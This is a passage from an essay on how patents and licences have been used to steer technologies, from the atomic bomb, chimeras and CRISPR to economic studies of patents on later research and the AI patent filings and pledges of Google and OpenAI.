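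This kept a document out of German hands, but it did not keep the idea from German scientists. Chemists in Berlin discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and physicists in several countries quickly saw that a chain reaction might be possible. A British patent would not have stopped a German bomb programme anyway.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, went much further by requiring everyone who worked on it to assign their inventions to the government. Picker (2014) quotes the US secretary of war, Henry Stimson, as saying that governments held these rights "in a fiduciary sense", leaving their final ownership to be settled later. According to a story on the website of the public broadcaster WVIA (2008), the policy reflected worries that scientists who owned patents might try to control how the government used their inventions, and that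 an outsider might patent something important first. Szilard fought the project to be compensated for his earlier patent.

The US government filed its patent applications for the atomic bomb under a law that let it keep them secret. Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* describes the aim as a postwar patent monopoly over the whole field of atomic energy. His article *Patenting the bomb* calls the scheme an ad hoc attempt at legal control.

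The scheme largely succeeded in preventing private ownership of the new industry, since the government left the war with patents on nearly everything in atomic research. How much the patents added to the government's control is less clear. During the war, it was military secrecy that kept others out, because the owner of a secret patent application can't sue anyone over it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave the government direct control over nuclear materials, a much stronger power than any patent. The patents were a precaution in case Congress failed to pass such a law.

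### A patent on part-human animals

In 1997 Stuart Newman, a cell biologist at New York Medical College, applied for a patent on chimeras, animals that contain cells from more than one species. His application described mixing cells from human embryos with cells from the embryos of monkeys, apes or other animals. He was working with Jeremy Rifkin, a veteran campaigner against biotechnology, and neither of them wanted to make or sell a chimera.

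They stood to benefit from either decision by the patent office. If it granted the patent, they could refuse to license it and, until about the end of 2017, sue anyone in the United States who made such an animal. If it refused, they hoped the refusal would establish that nobody could patent a partly human creature.

Newman has since played down the first aim. He told Donnelly (2005), in *The peril and promise of mix and match biotech*, that he was only trying to show that people had not thought hard enough about biotechnology. Rifkin was more combative. When scientists discussed making part-human, part-mouse embryos, he warned that they would be liable for infringement if the patent issued. Kamenetsky, in *Chimera conflict*, quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues would then "determine who will be able to exploit" the technique.

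In April 1998 the commissioner of patents, Bruce Lehman, announced that the application would never succeed, although patent officials normally say nothing about pending applications. Dowie (2004), in *Gods and Monsters*, reports that Lehman vowed not to patent half-human "monsters" or other "immoral inventions".

The patent office relied on a narrower argument, based on its policy against patents on people. The Washington Post (1998) explained that this policy rested on the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, but that the office had never had to decide how human an animal must be to count as a person. In June 1999 an examiner rejected the claims partly because their broadest reading "embraces a human being", according to BioCentury's *PTO turns down Rifkin gambit* (1999). The office issued a final refusal on 11 February 2005. Animal People's *Patent on hybrid human denied* (2005)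 reports that Newman had hoped for this outcome.

The refusal was a modest victory. Making chimeras remained legal, and Newman was denied the only private means of stopping others from doing so. The refusal may have discouraged some investors, who could no longer count on a patent, but university scientists could carry on. The blog Patent Baristas thought it settled nothing, because the office already granted patents on mice with human immune systems. In 2011 Congress banned patents on any "human organism" without defining the term. That ban is firmer than an examiner's decision, but it does not answer Newman's question about where to draw the line.

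Newman and Rifkin might also have struggled to get an injunction, even with a granted patent. Under the *eBay* test, they could have argued that no payment would make up for the creation of an animal they thought nobody should make. But they would have lost no sales, and a judge might have hesitated to block medical research for patent owners who wanted nobody to do it.

### The Broad Institute's gene-editing licences

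CRISPR is a tool that lets scientists cut DNA at a chosen place and change the genes there. The Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard owns many of the basic patents on using it in plants and animals, and the University of California leads a rival group of patent owners. Companies that want to sell CRISPR products therefore usually need permission from one or both sides.

Broad's 2014 licence to Editas Medicine, a company developing treatments for human diseases, contained two ethical restrictions, according to Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues (2017) in *The rise of the ethical license*. In September 2016 Broad announced a licence to the seed company Monsanto with three more. Rozen gave Broad's reasons for the agricultural terms in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*. Caribou, a company on the Californian side of the patent dispute, has used similar restrictions.

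| Licence | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|
| Broad, agriculture | Gene drives; creating sterile seeds; modifying tobacco, except for basic research or to manufacture other products |
| Broad to Editas, human medicine | Editing human embryos, eggs or sperm; editing animal cells to make organs for transplant into people |
| Caribou, limited use | Gene drives; editing human embryos or reproductive cells; several ordinary commercial activities, such as large-scale drug screening |

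A gene drive passes a genetic change to more offspring than usual, so the change can spread through a wild population. A gene drive might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but Broad was concerned that it could also disrupt ecosystems. Sterile seeds would force farmers to buy new seed every year. Broad banned the tobacco work because smoking is harmful.

These terms apply to a large part of the industry. Broad has issued more than 200 non-exclusive gene-editing licences since 2014, according to the Broad Institute's *Licensing gene editing systems*. The seed company DuPont Pioneer, which controlled other important CRISPR patents, agreed to license them jointly with Broad and to require users to accept the same three agricultural bans. A company that breaks the terms risks losing its licence and being sued.

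No lawsuit seems to have tested the bans, and it is unclear what they have prevented. Nobody had ever sold sterile seeds of this kind, so Monsanto gave up little by promising not to make them. A patent owner that asks companies to give up more will usually earn less from its licences. Guerrini and colleagues point out that companies expect a discount for accepting restrictions, so an owner that needs the income may leave them out.

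The best-known misuse of CRISPR happened outside this licensing system. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. No patent owner had stopped him, though the Chinese authorities later punished him. Broad refuses to license CRISPR for this kind of editing, but it lets academic and nonprofit laboratories do research without a licence. Its terms therefore constrain companies most, because they need a secure right to sell a product.

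### Esvelt's plan to require openness

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, wanted to use patents against academic scientists in particular. In 2014 he had worked out, mostly on paper, how to build a gene drive with CRISPR. A few months later a laboratory in California independently had the same idea and used it to turn fruit flies yellow, with imperfect safety precautions. Esvelt feared that a single escaped fly could spread the change across the country and ruin public trust in scientists.

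In October 2016 Esvelt proposed that scientists should have to disclose their plans before starting any gene-drive experiment, and follow agreed safety procedures. Laboratories that refused would not get a patent licence. MIT Technology Review's *Stop “Gene Spills” Before They Happen* (2016) reports that he compared this to "copyleft", in which programmers use their copyright to keep software open. Biologists often keep their plans secret because they fear that a competitor will publish first. Esvelt said most of them would accept openness if everyone else had to. The owner of a patent that everyone needs might be able to provide that assurance, which no scientist can create alone.

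The law professor Jacob Sherkow thought Esvelt's plan to use patents to make scientists disclose their gene-drive work could succeed, though Esvelt might have to sue people. This was a serious obstacle because American patent owners traditionally do not sue academics for doing basic research, and Esvelt did not own the patents. Harvard had filed the gene-drive application, and he was still talking to lawyers at Harvard and MIT about using their CRISPR patents. One of the universities would therefore have had to take scientists to court to enforce the plan.

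Esvelt's plan does not seem to have produced the open system he wanted. In slides for the European Parliament, he was still calling for a public registry that would require community sponsorship before an experiment (Esvelt, 2020). He also wrote that intellectual property prevented for-profit use of gene drives. The patents may be only part of the reason, because a gene drive spreads by itself, which makes it hard to sell repeatedly to the same customer.

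### Private rules without public accountability

Broad and Esvelt both wanted to set rules for technologies that could affect people who would never sign a licence. De Graeff, Dijkman and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Governance of Biotechnology*, object that this lets the patent owner alone decide what social responsibility means. A farmer or a patient cannot vote on the terms and has no right to a hearing or an appeal. Someone could accept all of Broad's bans and still make this objection.

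Feeney, Cockbain and Sterckx, in *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing*, object that the law that lets a careful owner forbid gene drives would also let a careless one permit them, or forbid something useful. They cite Myriad Genetics, which used its patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to stop competitors from offering wider and cheaper tests. Even a well-meaning owner may change its policy when it needs money or has new management. They also worry that private rules could make governments feel less urgency to pass laws.

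Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, wants governments to exercise this power instead. The Ford School's *Shobita Parthasarathy calls for patent regulation in rapidly-advancing gene editing* (2018) reports her view that existing biotechnology laws are badly outdated. Feeney and colleagues describe her proposal for a committee of officials and other experts to advise on gene-editing patents. The government could then allow some patents, require licensing of others in the public interest, and refuse to grant the most dangerous ones. She based the proposal partly on how Congress controlled patents on atomic weapons in the 1940s.

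Feeney and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem. A committee would have to settle the same moral disagreements that slow ordinary legislation, and people would fight over who sat on it. If the government appointed the members, the public might have little more say than it has over Broad. The wartime atomic patents support this concern, since a government owned them and almost nobody outside the programme knew they existed.

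Guerrini and colleagues defend the licences as a temporary measure. A patent owner can act before a legislature has agreed on rules, and the inventor may be the first to see how someone could misuse the technology. A licence is enforceable in court, unlike most professional guidelines. A patent also expires, so its restrictions give society time to deliberate without becoming permanent. Guerrini and colleagues see private licences as an addition to public rules, and urge owners to publish their terms and reasons.

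This reply is strongest for insulin. When Toronto started testing the drug, there was no effective public protection for its rules to displace, and patients needed protection from bad batches before a new law could be passed. The MRC saw its licences as a stopgap until Parliament passed a law on such medicines, which the MRC helped to draft. In the United States, however, Congress did not require government tests until around the time Toronto's basic patents expired. Perhaps Toronto's tests had made a law unnecessary, or perhaps they had let Congress put it off, as Feeney and colleagues would fear.

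The reply applies less well to Broad's licences. There was little specific law on gene drives in 2016, but a United Nations body had recommended a moratorium on sterile seeds in 2000. Rozen conceded that American agencies already oversaw many of the issues that the licences covered. Tobacco was legal, and lawmakers had debated its risks for decades, so on tobacco Broad was adding its own judgment to a decision that elected governments had already made.

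### Can influence without profit be undue?

The usual legal tests for patent abuse would miss most of these cases, because they cover deception, collusion or control beyond the patent's claims. An owner who openly refuses to license gene drives does none of these things, but can still do harm without earning anything from it. *The Regulatory Role of Patents in Innovative Health Research* (2021) argues that private organisations should not have absolute discretion over patents in areas such as health, because the state grants them their monopoly.

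A licence can't permit anything that the law forbids, so a mistaken restriction mainly hurts people who would have benefited from the use it blocks. For example, Broad barred Editas from using its licence to make animal organs for transplant. Guerrini and colleagues count this among the socially beneficial restrictions. Yet people die waiting for organs, and if every owner of CRISPR patents imposed the same ban permanently, some of those people might die because of it, even if the owners made no money from the ban.

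It can also be hard to tell whether an owner is acting on principle, because a company that excludes a use from one licence may be saving it for a more profitable deal. Caribou's licence puts gene drives and embryo editing in the same list as drug screening and other activities that the company might want to charge more for. Published reasons like Rozen's help outsiders judge, although an owner's real reason may differ from the published one.

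The University of Toronto's control over insulin was easier to justify than most patent holders' control over an invention. Its quality rules dealt with dangers in the drug itself, and any competent company could apply for a licence. In Britain, a public body held the patent. The university also refused to give its first partner a monopoly. Its control of advertising and prices was more intrusive, but it served patients who had no substitute for the drug.

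Broad could reply that it forbids nothing and only declines to help. That is a fair answer to a tobacco company, which can still breed its plants in other ways, but it would be a poor answer to a patient who needed an organ if Broad owned the only workable method of growing it.

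## What statistical studies find about patents and later research

Economists estimate how much patents hold back later research by comparing inventions that somebody controlled with similar inventions that anyone could use. A simple comparison can mislead, because people tend to patent their most promising inventions, which would attract more research anyway. A convincing study therefore needs cases where something unrelated to an invention's promise determined whether anyone controlled it.

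### Celera's genes

The race to read the human genome produced an accident of this kind. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and later adopted a rule of posting its data online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, started its own effort in 1999 and released an incomplete draft in 2001. By 2003 the public project had resequenced all of Celera's genes, which made them free for everyone. Until then, a company that wanted to use one of Celera's genes in a product needed Celera's permission.

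In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2010) followed 1,682 Celera genes until 2009. Celera controlled the data on these genes by contract, not by patent, and required anyone who wanted the data to accept its terms first. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though they knew the data would soon be free.

By 2009, laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3.0 per cent of Celera's genes, compared with 5.4 per cent of the genes that the public project released in 2001. But Celera's genes were less promising to begin with, because the public project had deliberately sequenced genes of known medical importance, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease. Williams adjusted for this using the number of papers that scientists had published about each gene before 2001. The table shows how far Celera's genes lagged with and without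 that adjustment. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from her standard errors.

| Outcome by 2009 | Average for all genes | Celera shortfall, unadjusted | Celera shortfall, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers since 2001 | 2.2 | 0.88 | 0.33 (0.13 to 0.52) |
| At least tentative link to a trait or disease | 45.3% | 16.2 points | 15.8 points (12.9 to 18.7) |
| Well-established link to a trait or disease | 8.1% | 2.7 points | 1.7 points (0.5 to 2.9) |
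| Use in a diagnostic test | 6.0% | 2.3 points | 1.4 points (0.4 to 2.4) |

Williams puts the loss at 20 to 30 per cent. The adjusted figures in the table range more widely, from 15 per cent of the average for papers to 35 per cent for tentative links. The estimate for diagnostic tests, the only commercial product she measured, is about 23 per cent but could plausibly be from 7 to 40 per cent.

Past papers are an imperfect guide to a gene's promise, so she also compared each gene with itself over time. When a gene became free, scientists began publishing about 0.11 more papers on it per year, a large increase relative to the average of 0.24. The increase began in the first year and lasted.

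Her cleanest comparison uses only Celera's genes. The public project ended Celera's control over 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and there is no sign in earlier research that the project chose the more promising genes first. Scientists soon published at similar rates on both groups, but they knew less about what the genes in the 2003 group did, and this gap had not closed by 2009. The results are consistent with an extra year of Celera's control permanently setting back progress by a year, although the gap was statistically significant only in some years.

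In theory, Celera and its customers should have been able to agree on licences that let useful research go ahead. Williams suggests several reasons why they might not have. A company had to reveal its idea in order to negotiate, and Celera could then have developed something similar itself. Companies also tended to negotiate after making a discovery, when Celera could demand more because they had already invested in the research (hold-up).

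The fall in academic research is more surprising, since Celera let academics use its data for non-commercial work. One scientist told Williams that she wasn't sure whether the terms allowed her to share the data with her graduate students. Others may have hoped to commercialise their results. A company that lets academics study its safety method for free might still deter them if its terms are unclear.

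The study may overstate the total loss. Scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead, in which case society lost only the difference in value between the two projects. Celera's arrival also seems to have sped up the public project. The study takes that arrival as given, so it cannot show whether medicine would have been better off without Celera.

### Patents on genes

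Actual gene patents seem to have done much less harm. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, linked the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later scientific research and commercial investment. They found that patented genes already looked more valuable before they were patented, so a simple comparison with unpatented genes would have made the effect of patents on later work look more favorable than it was.

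They dealt with this problem in two ways. They compared genes in patent applications that were granted with genes in applications that were rejected, and they used differences between patent examiners, some of whom grant applications more readily than others. Applicants have little control over who examines their applications, so the assignment is somewhat random. Both methods suggested that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on later research.

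Even if the average effect is near zero, a few patents could still have been harmful. Myriad's patents, for example, could have kept better breast cancer tests off the market. Researchers might also have been wary of a gene while a patent application was pending, whether or not it was eventually granted, which would make the two groups of genes look more alike.

### Patents that courts struck down

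Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, covered many more technologies. They examined 1,357 Federal Circuit decisions on patent validity from 1983 to 2008. The court struck down at least one claim in 39 per cent of them. For each patent, they counted how often other owners' patents cited it in the five years after the decision. Applicants must disclose relevant earlier patents even if a court has invalidated them, so later patents can still cite an invalidated one.

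An initial comparison of invalidated and surviving patents showed no difference in later citations, but it could have hidden any harm the surviving patents did. Owners probably fight hardest for patents on technology that is becoming more valuable, so the surviving patents may have been the ones that would have attracted the most citations anyway.

The court's random assignment of judges offers a solution. A computer picks three judges for each case, and the share of cases in which a judge voted to invalidate the patent ranged from 24 to 76 per cent. Galasso and Schankerman used the judges' votes in other cases to estimate how likely each panel was to invalidate a patent, and the estimates ranged from 16 to 58 per cent. Some patents were therefore invalidated because of the panel they drew, and the study measures how this affected citations.

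Citations to a patent rose by about 50 per cent after it was invalidated. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 3 to 120 per cent. A simpler calculation implied that citations tripled, so the evidence that they rose is stronger than the evidence for how much.

Two details make it more likely that the patents had been blocking other inventors. No increase was detectable in the first two years after a decision, but publicity from the court case would have had a quicker effect. Invalidation also made no detectable difference for patents more than 15 years old, which had little time left to block anyone.

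The effect of invalidating a patent varies widely between fields. Galasso and Schankerman estimate that invalidation increased citations by 178 per cent in computers and communications, 203 per cent in electronics and 320 per cent in medical instruments and biotechnology. They found no significant effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical inventions. Patents hindered later research mainly in fields where products combine many patented parts and many companies own the patents, as the theory of patent thickets would predict.

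The figures for individual fields are less reliable than the overall pattern, because they rest on the assumption that the effect in each field depends on the field's complexity and how concentrated its patents are. When the economists analysed each field separately, the effect remained large in computers, but the estimate for electronics was too uncertain to be informative.

The effect depended even more on the size of the companies. Invalidating a patent owned by a large company (one with more than 102 recent patents) increased citations by small companies by about 520 per cent, with a very wide confidence interval of about 50 to 2,500 per cent. For other combinations of large, medium and small companies, the effect was not statistically significant. Small companies have few patents to trade in a cross-licence, which may explain why they had more trouble reaching an agreement. Non-practising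 entities cannot account for the result, because they appeared in only 12 of the cases.

A citation is only a rough sign that someone built on an earlier invention. For medical instruments, Galasso and Schankerman therefore also counted requests to the US Food and Drug Administration for approval of related products, and these requests increased after patents were invalidated too. For drugs, they counted clinical trials and again found no significant effect.

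The larger weakness is that the patents studied were very unusual. Only about one US patent in 2,000 reaches the Federal Circuit in a dispute over validity, and those that do are more valuable than most. Even among these, the effect was close to zero for most. The results also cover only the removal of existing patents, so they don't show what would happen if inventors knew from the start that they could not get one.

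### Why the results differ

The studies of Celera's genes and of gene patents reached different results partly because they examined different rights. Scientists had to agree to Celera's terms to obtain its data. But anyone can read a patent without agreeing to anything, and American patent owners rarely sue academics for basic research, so many scientists could have ignored gene patents.

An AI company's terms for using its model or seeing its safety data are contracts like Celera's. If the comparison holds, these terms could hold back outside safety research more than the company's patents do.

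The gene patent results are harder to reconcile with the large effect that Galasso and Schankerman found in biotechnology. The most likely explanation is that the two studies looked at different kinds of patents. Sampat and Williams studied gene patents in general, most of which were never litigated, while Galasso and Schankerman studied patents that reached the Federal Circuit, which somebody wanted badly enough to pay for a long lawsuit. A few important patents could block a great deal of research even if the typical patent blocks none.

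AI safety methods most resemble the computer patents in the court study, since developers combine many techniques and many companies own patents on them. On that evidence, the most worrying case would be one where a large AI company owns an important patent on output filters and a small start-up wants to improve them. But the study ends in 2008, six years before *Alice* made software patents much easier to attack. A weak patent might deter fewer people today, or the cost of fighting it might still deter a small company just as much.

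### When governments force owners to license

During the First World War, the United States seized German-owned patents and then licensed many of them to American companies. In a 2012 article covering nearly 130,000 chemical inventions, the economists Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena compared the narrow fields of chemistry in which American companies received these licences with other chemical fields, before and after the licensing. They estimated that the licensing increased invention by Americans in those fields by about 20 per cent.

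The war also cut off German imports, which gave American chemical companies another reason to invent. Comparing one chemical field with another removes much of this problem, since the whole industry lost its German suppliers, but the loss may have been worst in the fields where German companies had the most useful patents.

A second test comes from a 1956 antitrust settlement that required the Bell System, which ran most of America's telephone network, to license nearly 8,000 existing patents without charge. In a 2020 article, Martin Watzinger and three other economists compared citations to Bell's patents with citations to similar patents owned by others, and found that the settlement led to a lasting increase in inventions building on Bell's work. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated the increase at 17 per cent over the first five years and attributed it mainly to young and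 small companies, which fits the court study.

The increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell still controlled the market for telephone equipment, so a competitor with free use of Bell's patents had few customers to sell to. The settlement also kept Bell out of most other businesses, and some of the 17 per cent increase may have occurred because companies in those businesses no longer feared competing with it.

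Bell's experience suggests a limit on what an AI company could achieve by opening its safety patents. An outside start-up would gain little from free use of a patented tool for monitoring a model's internal activations if the company didn't let anyone else see those activations.

Neither episode shows what regular compulsory licensing would do. Bell and the German companies had already made their inventions when the governments acted, so losing control of them could not have discouraged that work. Companies that expected to lose their patents might do less research. There is some evidence against this, since Moser, with Joerg Baten and Nicola Bianchi, later found that German companies whose patents the Americans had licensed went on to patent more. The companies may have been responding to new competition, or may have regarded the seizure as a wartime exception.

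### Hold-up and patent trolls

There is less evidence on hold-up, because licence terms are usually confidential. Alexander Galetovic, Stephen Haber and Ross Levine tested the theory indirectly in 2015, using prices. They reasoned that if owners of patents on technical standards were charging excessive royalties, quality-adjusted prices should fall more slowly in industries that depend on those patents, such as mobile phones. They found that these prices fell faster than any others in the American economy, and that progress in these industries did not speed up after court decisions weakened the patent owners' bargaining position.

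These results are evidence against any claim that hold-up crippled the phone industry, but much weaker evidence that hold-up did not happen. Computer chips improved so quickly that phones could have become cheaper every year even if royalties were too high, and nobody knows how fast prices would have fallen without hold-up. Similarly, the price of using a chatbot could drop quickly even if an excessive royalty kept one useful filter out of it.

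Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Scott Kominers studied lawsuits by non-practising entities. They reported in 2019 that these firms tend to sue companies that have a lot of cash, including cash from business unrelated to the patent. Ordinary companies suing over patents did not choose their targets this way. Companies that settled with a non-practising entity, or lost to one in court, substantially cut their research afterwards.

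The choice of targets is good evidence that many of these lawsuits were opportunistic. The effect on research is less certain, because companies that settle may differ from those that get a case dismissed. For instance, their products may have infringed, or their business may already have been in trouble.

The two studies are compatible, although people often cite them on opposite sides of the debate over patent reform. Galetovic and his colleagues looked at the prices of whole products in a few industries, while Cohen and his colleagues looked at individual companies after a lawsuit. A troll can seriously damage the companies it sues without visibly changing the price of a phone. For AI safety, the harm to sued companies may be more relevant, since a company under financial pressure from a lawsuit might cut safety research that brings in no revenue.

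### What patents disclose

Patents are supposed to help later researchers by making inventions public. Arti Rai, a law professor at Duke University, examined 135 patents from 40 companies that rely on AI to discover drugs. Only four mentioned AI, according to Duke Law's *AI is flooding the zone with patents* (2025). The companies advertise their use of AI to customers and investors. Rai thinks they leave it out of their patents because an inventor must be human, and disclosing how much a machine contributed could put the patent at risk.

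Rai's count shows that a search for the word "AI" in patents would badly underestimate how much companies use it. It is not evidence that patents on AI methods conceal those methods, because the companies Rai studied were patenting drugs, and a drug patent has to explain how to make and use the drug, not how anyone came up with it. A patent on a safety classifier must describe the classifier well enough for a skilled engineer to build it. If AI systems begin to invent safety methods, their owners will have the same reason as the drug companies to keep quiet about the AI's role.

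A patent can also describe a method accurately without showing that it works well. Rai and Janet Freilich compared patents from 116 AI-based drug companies with those from similar traditional companies. Duke Law reports that 23 per cent of the AI companies had tested on live animals before obtaining their patent, against 47 per cent of the traditional ones. The gap supports Rai's concern that AI makes it easy to patent ideas that nobody has properly checked, although animal tests are only one sign of reliability and a company might do them later.

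The same could happen with safety methods. A company could use a language model to draft hundreds of plausible patent applications for filters and monitors without finding out which would stop a determined attacker. Rai points out that publishing such speculation without patenting it causes a different problem, because it can count as prior art and prevent whoever later does the careful work from getting a patent. Defensive publication would be less attractive if it removed the incentive to test a method.

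### What a study of AI safety methods would need

None of these studies measures whether patents speed up or slow down the adoption of an AI safety method. Most measure later inventions, but a company can patent a better filter and never use it, or install an existing filter without inventing anything.

To study adoption, researchers would first need a list of safety methods chosen without regard to whether anyone had patented them. They would then record which developers used each method, in which products and from what date. Outsiders can test some of this, for example by checking a chatbot's answers for a known watermark. To find out whether a developer monitors its model internally, they would need published safety reports, or access through an auditor or regulator.

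They would also have to read patent claims to find out which methods the patents cover, and in which countries. Ideally they would have records of licence negotiations, including failed ones. Without these records, a developer that rejected a filter because of the royalty would look the same as one that rejected it because it blocked too many harmless answers.

Even with all this information, researchers would still have to allow for companies' tendency to patent their most promising methods. The examiner lottery that Sampat and Williams used for genes could help, by letting researchers compare methods whose applications went to generous examiners with similar methods whose applications went to strict ones. Comparing countries would work less well, because a developer often runs the same model everywhere. An American patent could therefore affect which safeguards French users get, even if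 the inventor never applied for a patent in France.

The biggest obstacle is the small number of cases. Ten large developers and twenty safety methods would give 200 combinations, but one patent could affect all ten developers at once, so there would be closer to twenty independent cases. Such a study could detect only a very large effect. Adding the many small companies that build products on other companies' models would help show how the effect varies with company size, but researchers would still need more patented methods to compare.

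The study would also miss any safety method that was never invented because there was no prospect of patenting it. Williams (2017), in *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?*, distinguishes whether the prospect of a patent encourages invention from how existing patents affect later work and from the value of disclosure. Someone deciding whether to ban patents on safety methods would need to answer all three questions.

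## What AI developers have filed and promised

Nobody has measured how patents affect the use of AI safety methods, but patent records and company statements show what developers have patented and what they have promised to do with those patents. The largest developers mostly present their patents as a defence against other people's lawsuits. Few have made promises that a competitor could rely on in court.

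### Why companies patent what they publish

Defensive publication should keep competitors from patenting a method, but it gives a company no patent to countersue with if a competitor sues over something else. Suzanne Michel, then a senior patent lawyer at Google, told a symposium in 2013 that a company has to build a large patent portfolio if its rivals are all building them, a situation she called "mutually assured destruction."

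Calvin and Leung, who quote her, use this idea to explain why Google, Microsoft and Facebook collected AI patents while publishing research and giving away software. Publishing helps a company recruit researchers, who want credit for their work. Apple, for instance, started publishing its machine learning research in 2017 after its secrecy had made hiring harder. Free software can also attract customers to a company's paid cloud services. Google and Facebook collected patents even though they opposed most kinds of software patent, which they and Amazon urged the Supreme Court to invalidate in 2014.

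AI developers had seen from the smartphone industry how expensive a patent war could be. In 2011 Apple and Google spent more on patent lawsuits and purchases than on research and development. That year Google agreed to pay about $12 billion for Motorola, largely for its patents.

A patent can deter a competitor from suing only if it covers something the competitor does, so a patent on a safety filter would be a good deterrent if every chatbot used the filter. A company may therefore patent a safety method with no intention of restricting its use. If it later changes its mind, it could threaten competitors most effectively with patents on the most widely used methods.

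Companies have said little to rule out suing over their AI patents. In 2018 Google and DeepMind said that they "hold patents defensively, not with the intent to start fights". Facebook said only that its filings did not indicate any current or future plans, and IBM said that its AI patents reflected its commitment to fundamental research. Calvin and Leung worried that one large company could set off a wave of lawsuits, and gave IBM as an example because it had many AI patents and a struggling core business. No such wave seems to have followed.

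They also thought that AI patents might be so hard to get that they would cause little trouble, since the US patent office initially rejected over 90 per cent of AI applications, compared with an overall rejection rate of 48 per cent. The comparison is misleading because the first figure counts initial rejections, which most applications in any field receive, while the second counts applications that ultimately failed.

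Many AI researchers dislike patents on their field, whatever the owner intends. When DeepMind's first filings became public, IPKat (2018), a blog on intellectual property, contrasted them with the company's emphasis on openness and wondered how researchers would react. A year later, an older Google patent angered researchers.

### Google's patent on dropout

Dropout is a way to keep a neural network from memorising its training examples instead of learning general patterns. For each example, the training program switches off some of the network's units at random, so that no unit depends too heavily on particular others. Geoffrey Hinton and his students at the University of Toronto published the technique in July 2012. They filed a first patent application that December, within the year that American law allows after publication. Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013 and came to own the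 patent.

*System and method for addressing overfitting in a neural network* (Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2016) claims a technique for reducing overfitting in very general terms. Claim 1 covers training a network with several layers in which some units each have a probability of being disabled. For each training example, the computer decides which of these units to disable and processes the example without them. The claim applies regardless of what the network is used for.

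The patent office granted the patent in August 2016, but it attracted little attention until the summer of 2019, when a Reddit post presented it as having just taken effect. By then dropout was a standard tool. L'Oréal's lead data scientist tweeted "Seriously @GoogleAI ?" Synced (2019), an AI news site, pointed out that the patent was three years old. A lawyer told Synced that people could keep using dropout as long as Google did not sue, but that Google could wait until a company grew and then sue it.

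The alarm was partly misplaced. Google had included dropout in TensorFlow, its free machine learning software, and released TensorFlow under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence covers any Google patents that users would necessarily infringe by using Google's code. A company that trained its models with TensorFlow therefore already had a good argument that it was licensed, though a company that used Facebook's rival software, PyTorch, did not.

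The EFF, a digital rights group, had warned that Google could stop anyone else from using dropout until 2032, and that patents on such basic techniques could hold up progress in AI. Synced gave the expiry date as 3 September 2034. The later date is more plausible, because the 20-year patent term runs from the full application in August 2013, not from the preliminary one in 2012, and the patent office adds time for its own delays.

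Despite the complaints, Google received a second patent under the same title (2019) less than four weeks after Synced's article, and later a third (2021). It had applied for the second in 2016. But Google doesn't appear to have sued anyone over dropout. The dispute shows that a patent on a basic AI technique can be very broad and still may have little effect if its owner doesn't enforce it. It is harder to know whether any developer avoided dropout for fear of Google.

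### OpenAI's filings

One of dropout's inventors, Ilya Sutskever, left Google to help found OpenAI, which began with a much more generous attitude to patents. In its founding announcement, which Fortune (2015) quoted on 11 December, OpenAI promised that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world". It attached no conditions and did not explain what sharing would involve. Since anyone can already read a patent, people could reasonably have taken the promise to mean permission to use the inventions.

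For years OpenAI had no patents to share, because it filed no applications of its own until the middle of 2022, according to *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), an analysis by the patent research firm PatentVest. In August 2024, IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* counted eleven published American patents and applications. The patent office had already granted nine of them, some in only nine or ten months, although three to five years is common.

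IPKat inferred that OpenAI either intended to enforce its patents or wanted to be able to. The speed with which OpenAI sought them is also consistent with a defensive plan, because a company can't countersue over a patent that hasn't been granted. But it suggests that OpenAI wanted usable patents soon, which is hard to reconcile with an intention to give them away.

IPKat called the granted claims "remarkably broad". The claim it reproduces covers starting from an empty prompt, generating text according to the user's instructions, and editing the text when the user gives new ones. The claim is narrowed by a further requirement to train the model using the text it produced and examples that people have labelled or written. A company that built a writing tool on somebody else's model and did no training would not perform every step itself.

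Crouch (2024), a patent law professor, found a far broader claim in a pending application. The claim covered a system that receives a text and instructions and uses a language model to replace part of the text. Almost every AI writing assistant does this. Crouch doubted that the application disclosed any fundamentally new technology, so an examiner or a court would have good reason to reject a claim that broad.

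By July 2026 OpenAI owned 69 patent families, according to PatentVest. A family is a group of filings on the same invention, often in several countries. OpenAI had filed 49 of these itself and acquired the other 20 by buying a chip company, Rain, and a database company, Rockset. These counts overstate how much was invented, because PatentVest found only about 35 distinct inventions among the 69 families. However, they may also miss recent filings, since most applications filed since early 2025 were still secret.

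### The pledge of October 2024

On 11 October 2024, OpenAI promised to use its patents only defensively (IPWatchdog, 2024). The copy of *Our approach to patents* (2025) on OpenAI's website is dated 4 February 2025, but the pledge has the same wording that the press quoted in October.

OpenAI promised in one sentence to "only use our patents defensively" so long as the other party does not do any of several things. Crouch objected that OpenAI defined neither defensive use nor the harmful activities that would end it. Companies usually use "defensive" to mean countersuing somebody who has sued them. If OpenAI meant that, it would not need an exception to countersue, and the exceptions would matter mainly because they let OpenAI sue first.

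OpenAI's protection ends for anyone who would "threaten or assert a claim" or "initiate a proceeding". Because OpenAI did not limit this to patent claims, the newspapers and authors who have sued it over copyright seem to have lost the protection. The start-up with the chatbot filter would lose it by asking the patent office to cancel one of OpenAI's patents, because that starts a proceeding. The claim may not even have to be against OpenAI, since the words "against us" come later in the sentence, after a condition that also ends the protection for people who help others with such activities. That condition could apply to an expert witness, or to a company that gives a defendant evidence that one of OpenAI's inventions was not new.

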